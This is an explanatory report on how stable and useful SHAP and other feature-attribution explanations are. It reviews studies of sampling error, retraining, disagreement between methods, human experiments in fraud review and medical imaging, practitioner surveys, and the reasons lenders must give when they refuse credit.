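A developer who uses SHAP values to choose a suspicious feature for testing would want a second calculation to point to the same feature. It often doesn't. SHAP values can change for four reasons, and an analyst can measure each by varying one thing and holding the others fixed:

| Source of variation | What the analyst varies | What the analyst holds fixed |
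|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the estimate | The random sets of known features | Model, input, background rows, method |
| Background data | The rows that fill in absent features | Model, input, feature sets, method |
| Retraining | The seed that starts the random draws in training | Training data, input, method |
| Choice of method | SHAP, LIME, gradients and so on | Model, input |

Of the reasons SHAP values change, only sampling is purely a source of calculation error. Using new background rows changes what it means for a feature to be absent, retraining changes the model being explained, and another method may measure a different quantity.

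### Repeating the calculation on one model

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "explanation multiplicity" to mean substantially different explanations of the same prediction from repeated runs of the same procedure. They trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to a transformer for tables, on two small datasets and two with about 45,000 people each. They then explained every test row five times with KernelSHAP, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. SHAP's official tutorials also widely use 100 background rows.

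The table shows how often the transformer's top feature changed. The transformer's three highest-ranked features changed more often than any other model's on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Test rows | Rows on which the five runs disagreed | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

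Rankings can change this much even when the scores hardly move. If two features score 0.050 and 0.048, a change of 0.003 in either can swap their order. Hwang and colleagues also measured the overall distance between the scores from each pair of runs, and it almost never exceeded their benchmark for random variation. The SHAP values would therefore have passed a stability check based on the size of the scores, although most people read them as a ranked list.

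The experiments also help separate the error from sampling feature sets from the effect of the background. Diabetes has eight features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 256 feature sets, and the differences between runs came from the background rows. These differences almost disappeared when every run used the whole training set as background. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 feature sets, of which the program evaluated at most 1,024. Even with the whole training set as background, the top three features still changed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the two kinds of neural network, probably because the feature sets were chosen at random.

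Using more background rows makes the feature rankings more stable but takes more computing time. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the transformer's top three features changed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Explaining the 9,000 test rows once with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At the same speed, 1,600 background rows would take about 16 days.

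An option that requires less computation is to summarise the training data with K-Means clustering and use 100 typical rows as the background. This made repeated runs much more alike, but it also changed which features ranked highest. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was 100 random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that a SHAP estimate is close to the value the analyst wanted.

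A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. The transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs, which would show readers how stable an explanation is.

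### High scores for disconnected inputs

Sampling error can even give a high score to an input that the model cannot use. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Units in these networks send on/off pulses, and each connection has a weight of 0, 1 or, in some versions, −1. A pixel cannot affect the output if all its connections to the hidden layer have a weight of 0.

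Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant when the size of its SHAP score exceeded a threshold. On average, 47% of these pixels had no working connection to the hidden layer.

Exact marginal SHAP values have Shapley's dummy property, which means that a feature the model doesn't use gets a score of zero. An estimate based on only some of the feature sets can give such a feature a nonzero score.

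The earlier loan example shows how. Suppose the bank's table has a third column, the customer number, which the model ignores. The exact SHAP values are 0.4 for income, 0.2 for debt and 0 for the customer number. KernelSHAP always requires the scores to add up to 0.6, the applicant's score minus the baseline. With three features there are six other sets to evaluate, all with equal weight. Suppose the program happens to draw only these three:

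| Known features | Expected score minus baseline | What the fit tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.3 | income = 0.3 |
| Debt | 0.1 | debt = 0.1 |
| Income and customer number | 0.3 | income + customer number = 0.3 |

Scores that matched all three rows would total 0.4 instead of the required 0.6, so the fit spreads the missing 0.2 across the features. The best fit gives income 0.3, debt 0.2 and the customer number 0.1. The missing 0.2 is the joint effect of income and debt, which can't be seen in any of the three sets. With all six sets, the customer number's score returns to zero.

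The results for the digit networks fit this explanation. The share of "relevant" pixels that were disconnected fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million, while the computing time rose from about 5 seconds to almost 3 minutes. The threshold also matters, because when it is low, a small error is enough to make a pixel count as relevant.

Kar and colleagues attribute the nonzero SHAP values of disconnected pixels to SHAP's treatment of the model as a black box. That is only partly right, since exact values for these pixels would be zero even without access to the weights. But an image of 784 pixels has far too many feature sets for an exact calculation, and someone who can read the weights can rule out disconnected pixels immediately.

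### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

More sampling cannot remove differences between models. A group of models has the Rashomon property if several of them predict about equally well but rely on different features. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Correlated features make this likely. Suppose a lender uses income and debt ratio, both rescaled so that the average applicant is at 0 and higher numbers are better. Suppose also that the two numbers are always equal. One training run produces model A, which calculates 6 × income + 4 × debt ratio. Another run produces model B, which calculates 4 × income + 6 × debt ratio. The two models give every applicant the same score, but their marginal SHAP values differ. For an applicant at −1 on both features, the results are:

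| | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt ratio | Main reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | −6 | −4 | Income |
| Model B | −10 | −4 | −6 | Debt ratio |
| Average | −10 | −5 | −5 | Tie |

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

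- Faithful: whenever a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness property of attributions, which concerns whether the scores add up to the right total.

The theorem assumes a form of the Rashomon property in which, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. Under that assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

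A complete ranking must put either income or debt ratio higher. If it puts income higher and is stable, it must also put income higher for model B. But model B gives more importance to debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to model B. Putting debt ratio higher fails in the same way for model A. This proof does not depend on Shapley's formula, so it applies to any other importance score with the same reversals.

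How much this matters depends on whether training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the features' roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two importances swapped. If the training procedure has no built-in preference for either feature, each importance order should appear half the time. Switching to conditional SHAP values doesn't generally help, because the same swap can reverse them too.

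The order of two features is unstable only when they are both correlated and similar in importance, which real features rarely are. In a test by Caraker and colleagues on artificial credit data, the order of income and debt ratio reversed only 8% of the time despite a correlation of 0.99, although they say the order can be as random as a coin flip. In data on 32,581 real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

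When both conditions hold, individual explanations can change a lot. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues split applicants' pay into five correlated parts, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

### How often rankings change after retraining

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 tree ensembles with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

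One reversal near the bottom of the ranking is enough to make a dataset unstable, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that the most important feature changed in that many datasets, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could reverse, which helps to explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest. The survey probably missed some unstable datasets, because 20 models are too few to detect every pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10%.

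Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast tumours. These 30 features form 435 pairs, and 87% of the pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks trained with different seeds. When they instead explained a single network 20 times, each time with a new sample of 50 background rows, only 11% of the pairs were unstable.

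Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than new background rows did on their two small datasets, but less on their two large ones. With more data, different training runs may produce more similar models. The breast tumour study ranked features by their average over many rows, which smooths out sampling noise that would still affect a single patient's explanation.

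Some of the instability attributed to retraining may also come from changes in the data split. In most of the breast tumour experiments, each new seed also changed which rows were in the training and test sets. For tree ensembles, 37% of pairs were unstable with this procedure, compared with 23% when Caraker and colleagues kept the training and test rows fixed.

### Averaging over many models

Under the theorem, a ranking can be stable if it includes ties. Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds, calculating each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and averaging those values across the models. In the lending example, this gives income and debt ratio an importance of 5 each, so the lender would report them as joint reasons.

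With real data the averages are almost never exactly equal, so an analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Let Δ be the average gap in importance between two features, σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, and M the number of models. The analyst calculates

Z = |Δ| / (σ / √M)

and treats the features as tied if Z is below 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. To put two features in the right order 95% of the time, the analyst needs about

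M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If the gap is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For two measures of tumour cell size, perimeter and area, the gap was only 0.15 standard deviations, so about 120 models would be necessary. With 25 models, Z would be 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and the analyst would report a tie.

The experiments support averaging across models, but less strongly for very similar features. With 25 models, reversals fell below 1% in one test on artificial data, but still occurred about 30% of the time for perimeter and area. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average of that size would use the same models. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen with another 50.

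Training 25 models can take 25 times as much computing time as training one, so Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only when the order of some features remains unclear.

The average also no longer describes any particular model. Model A gives more weight to income, but a reader who sees only a tie can't tell. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend that, for someone debugging a deployed model, the report give that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

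### Disagreement between methods

Explanations can also differ even when the model stays the same. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets, and asked data scientists in an online study how they resolved the disagreements.

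One way to measure disagreement is to count how many of the top features two explanations share. A stricter measure also requires the shared features to have the same rank. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and savings, they share two of their top three features, but neither has the same rank in both lists.

Krishna and colleagues found that the data scientists in their study had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and fell back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. This is a poor way to find a model's faults, because a developer who picks the explanation that looks most reasonable may discard the one that correctly shows the model using an unexpected cue.

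Han and colleagues showed that the methods describe the model over different inputs, so some disagreements disappear once it is clear what the scores should measure. For the model 2a + 3b, with the input (6, 1) and a baseline of zero, the plain gradient gives scores of 2 and 3 and ranks b first, while SHAP gives 12 and 3 and ranks a first. Both rankings are correct, because b has the steeper slope and a contributed more to the output.

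*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This loses one of the main attractions of post-hoc explanation, which is that it works without changing the model. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

Switching methods doesn't remove the effect of retraining either. On the breast tumour data, Caraker and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with permutation importance, the global method that shuffles one column at a time. The ranking was unstable for 41% of pairs under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, which suggests that the correlated features were largely responsible.

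Finally, as Kim and colleagues note, people can also manipulate explanations without changing a model's predictions, so an explanation may be misleading on purpose.

### Explaining one deployed model

SHAP's defenders can argue that differences between equally good models are a fact about the data, and that SHAP values should reflect them. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly describes each model. In the lending example, −6 and −4 are the right values for model A, and −4 and −6 are right for model B. The data don't determine which of the two features a model should rely on more. The differences also depend on the training procedure, because some tree ensembles come out identical for every seed when their settings leave no random choices.

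This is a good defence for someone explaining a single deployed model. If a lender used model A to refuse an applicant, it needs to explain model A, and that explanation isn't wrong just because the reason would have been different under model B.

The defence does not cover sampling error, because model A has only one correct set of SHAP values once the analyst has chosen the definition and the background. The analyst can repeat the calculation with different seeds and increase the number of feature sets until the important scores settle. Saving the seed makes an estimate repeatable but not more accurate. The analyst should also record the background rows, because different rows could give different values that are equally correct.

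Even if an exact explanation shows that model A relies more on income than on debt ratio, it doesn't show that income matters more for repaying a loan, or that next month's model will also rely more on income. An applicant who addresses the main reason given in a refusal letter may find that a retrained model gives a different main reason. A scientist who wants to know which features predict an outcome should compare many models, and treat features as tied where the data can't rank them.

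An auditor needs access to the deployed model, because two auditors who each train their own copy may disagree about whether a lender relies more on postcode than income. Caraker and colleagues prove that they disagree half the time when the two features are correlated and equally important.

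## Experiments with people who see the explanations

Even faithful and stable SHAP values don't help a fraud analyst who would have made the same decision without them. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve decisions, and few of these experiments are rigorous. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

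### What a fair comparison needs

To measure whether an explanation helps people, an experiment must include a group that sees the model's prediction without the explanation. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 78% when they see a prediction, and 78% when they see the same prediction with a heatmap. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would credit the heatmap with an eight-point gain that came entirely from the prediction.

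These experiments have to include some wrong predictions, because if the model is always right, any explanation that makes people follow it more often will look helpful. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, or automation bias, and ignoring correct advice is called underreliance. A good explanation would reduce one without increasing the other.

Researchers have to measure how well people perform as well as how confident they feel, because confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same.

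### Predicting a model and spotting its errors

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its output for seven new images. Most groups also saw a saliency map with each of the five studied images, but nobody saw maps while guessing. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps that did not depend on the model, to check whether having a map simply made people pay more attention.

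In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the predictions shown in the husky and fox tasks were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps.

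| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky result is some of the best experimental evidence for saliency maps. By the last test, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains. For leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did. No method helped with the foxes.

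Scores on deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where the important evidence is but not what it is. A map can reveal that a fox's ears mattered without revealing whether the model responded to their shape, length or colour. Their finding that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. Three tasks are too few to confirm it, but it fits the results, because a map that highlights the snow fully identifies what the husky model used, while one that highlights a fox's ears leaves the relevant feature unclear.

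*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use explanations to spot errors. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, covered Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When they saw Grad-CAM maps for predictions of bird species, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

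In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the model's own prediction was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For everyday photos, the figures were 51% and 30%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. Their results don't establish that the explanations caused this trust, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. They left out such a group because they had hidden the class names, so its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

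Participants valued the explanations even though they were poor at exposing errors. Across the methods in the study, participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

Saliency maps can also make people too sceptical. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, lists one by Yang and colleagues in which the maps helped people detect wrong predictions but made them worse at judging correct ones.

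### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues closely observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Participants used either the SHAP package or a package for generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Their task was to uncover common problems in building and evaluating models.

The data scientists tended to trust both tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. This happened with the additive models too, so SHAP's mathematics can't be the only cause. But the study compared the two tools only with each other, so it doesn't show whether data scientists would have found more or fewer problems with no tool at all.

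### Eight kinds of Shapley value in fraud review

The most detailed test of SHAP values with users is an April 2026 study by the University of Porto and Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people complete 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, but about two thirds had used Shapley explanations before. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM, so the study did not test explanations of deep networks.

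For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the data behind it. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers varied how the calculation filled in absent features, and included a control condition with no explanation. Every participant worked under several conditions, in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing.

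The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If people are right 75% of the time without an explanation, their odds of being right are 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise those odds to 3.57 to 1, or 78%. In the table, accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

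| What replaces an absent feature | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| The column's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| A random value from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Values from background rows (marginal) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
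| Values drawn separately for each column | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the known features (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a chosen prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Values from rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide enough that moderate effects remain possible. For someone who is right 75% of the time without help, the interval for accuracy runs from about 61% to 77% with marginal values and from about 71% to 84% with values drawn separately for each column. No version reliably shortened a typical review either, and filling in zeros lengthened it by about 16%.

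Every estimate for confidence is above 1, but only four of the eight intervals exclude 1. Three of those effects (the column average, conditional values and the altered case) remain significant after correction for testing eight versions. Marginal values, which many SHAP programs calculate, had no clear effect on confidence.

The two versions that raised confidence most were also the least accurately calculated, and they often named the wrong top feature. The researchers checked the network that estimated the Shapley values against a slower KernelSHAP calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% of the time for the altered case, compared with 90% when zeros replaced absent features.

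Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This pattern is a warning sign, but measuring overreliance directly would require comparing how often people accepted wrong predictions with and without an explanation.

The standard quality metrics did not predict which explanations users would find clear. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. Restricting the background to rows with certain predictions gave the best insertion score and the most concentrated explanations, but participants found those confusing too. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. The interface may have weakened this last test because it always showed four bars, regardless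 of how many features the full explanation included.

These metrics can still be useful for checking faithfulness. Because no version improved decisions, the study could compare the metrics only with how people felt about the explanations. Feedzai has a commercial interest in the subject, but a finding that explanations did not help analysts would not obviously help its sales, and the researchers released the records of the reviews.

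### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They all saw each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, along with the model's predictions. A random half also saw heatmaps over the X-rays.

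Every clinician received some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
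| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, showing heatmaps recovered only about two points of the lost accuracy. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance, and even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the loss.

The heatmaps did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should make a doctor suspicious of a pneumonia prediction. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A map that exposes a shortcut to a developer checking for one may mean little to a doctor trying to diagnose pneumonia.

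### Newer studies with medical images

An August 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* compared heatmaps with other kinds of explanation. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment in which 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photos, ten of which the model had classified correctly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's prediction and confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

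| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. The written explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a fluent explanation is easier to absorb than a heatmap, which people have to interpret.

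They also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photo. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 points, more than any version with an explanation, though the difference from even the least helpful of these, the written explanation, was not statistically significant. As in the fraud study, changes in confidence did not match changes in accuracy. Grad-CAM maps raised the physicians' confidence by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1), but the prediction alone did not raise it significantly.

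Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resistance to bad advice. Part of the reason may be that the physicians got only one case in nine right, so they had little accuracy to lose.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They read each scan once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and visual annotations. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. When the advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28).

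That odds ratio combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the annotations. A comparison with unannotated advice is more relevant, and the preprint abstract provides one. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotated advice reduced underreliance. The comparison must be with unannotated advice, since readers without AI had no advice to ignore. Ignoring correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice in this study, so an explanation that made readers more willing to follow the model was useful.

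The abstract describes the marks on the scans only as "annotations", and Yesil calls them overlays, but neither identifies them as saliency maps. An outline around a suspected bleed could come from a person or from a model trained to locate bleeding, and it wouldn't necessarily show what a separate classifier had used. The trial is therefore evidence that pointing to a possible finding helps readers, not specifically that saliency maps do.

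Two melanoma experiments tested explanations intended to resemble a dermatologist's, but their results differed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.34). In the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

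### Why some experiments find a benefit

Several of the studies labeled as having "found a benefit" or "found none" have more similar results than those labels suggest. The table shows how much more accurate people were when they saw an explanation with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. The neurosurgeon row comes from the systematic review of medical imaging, which describes 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans each.

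| Readers and task | Explanation | Added accuracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, melanoma | Dermatologist-like | 2.8 points | Yes |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | Heatmap | 2.3 points | No |
| Neurosurgeons, brain MRI | SmoothGrad | 0.8 points | No |
| Untrained people, melanoma | Grad-CAM | 0.7 points | No |

The interval for the biased model easily includes the dermatologists' gain of 2.8 points. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because small effects show up clearly only in studies with enough readers and cases. The neurosurgeons also saw the three conditions in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so practice could account for even their small gain. The physicians naming skin diseases are an exception to the pattern, since they did best with the prediction alone.

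The task makes a much larger difference. Grad-CAM added about 21 points when people had to predict the behavior of a model that relied on the background, and the map pointed directly to the answer. A doctor has to diagnose the patient, and knowing which pixels influenced the model helps with that indirectly at most.

An explanation may be most useful when checking it takes less effort than solving the case from scratch. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan and judge whether it shows blood. A fraud analyst who reads that a customer's age raised the score can confirm the age, but that doesn't show whether the payment was fraudulent. This difference would explain why annotations helped with brain scans and Shapley values did not help with fraud, although no study here varied the effort of checking alone. Checking also takes time. Correct annotated advice shortened the reading of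 a brain scan by only 1.8 seconds compared with no AI, and the interval included no change.

Expertise affects how much people benefit from correct visual annotations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, some doctors saw advice on chest X-rays with visual annotations and others saw it without them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the annotations significantly improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine doctors, while radiologists improved only slightly. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the non-radiologists would also have followed incorrect advice with annotations.

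The share of wrong predictions can reverse a result. If an explanation adds g points of accuracy when the model is right and costs h points when it is wrong, and the model is right with probability p, the average effect is

p × g − (1 − p) × h

In the melanoma experiment with untrained people, adding written explanations to the prediction raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. The model was right 83% of the time, so the explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the explanations would have no average effect when the model was right about 58% of the time, and would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points when it was right half the time. A hospital that adopts explanations because of a trial with an accurate model could therefore lose the benefit if the model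 performs much worse on the hospital's patients.

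## How the tools are used in practice and under the law

Companies mostly use attributions to check their own models, and the people affected by those models rarely see the results. Credit and data protection laws, however, give those people rights. For example, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons, and the applicant may want to dispute the decision.

### Who sees the explanations

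Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution. Engineers were the main audience. The study lists eight deployed uses, of which five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served borrowers or policyholders.

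Engineers found the tools useful. At a company that reads drivers' facial expressions from video, they saw that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth area, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But they could examine only one video at a time. Averaging heatmaps over 100 million frames gave them nothing meaningful, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames.

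Organisations did not show explanations to outsiders because some took too long to compute, some could have leaked private training data, and many differed from what experts in the field expected. Organisations generally treated the experts' judgement as correct. One firm that explained credit models for banks preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results did not match human intuition. This tests only whether an explanation is plausible, so if a credit model had relied on a strange cue, the firm would have preferred whichever method hid it.

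*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders (2020)* repeats the conclusion that explanations serve developers. It cites the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

Moshkovitz and colleagues report more recent figures from a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a project. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

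| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
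| Found that explanations helped significantly | 15 | 44.1% |
| Wanted explanations to comply with regulations | 3 | 8.8% |

The 24 users of attribution named 16 different methods. Since these methods often give conflicting explanations, two teams could easily have reached different conclusions about the same model.

These percentages are rough because the sample was small and not random. Of the 34 people, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, and people who liked the tools may have been more willing to answer. Even with a random sample of 34, the 95% interval for the share who found explanations significantly helpful would run from about 27% to 61%. The benefit is also self-reported, and the fraud analysts in the previous section gained confidence from some explanations without making better decisions.

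The survey's findings about audience match those of the earlier interviews. Of the 34 respondents, 21 had intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts. The question was about the intended audience and most respondents were academics, so those ten projects do not show that companies now explain decisions to customers.

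Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. Only 18% were mainly about attributions, so the figures describe the wider field of explainability.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22 (88%). A 12% error rate could not reduce the 77% to a minority, but it is about as large as the share of papers with user studies. That share was higher, at 19–20%, in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference. User studies seem uncommon in machine learning research, but the exact figure is uncertain.

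### From attributions to reasons for a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the rule, lenders need not give a particular number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

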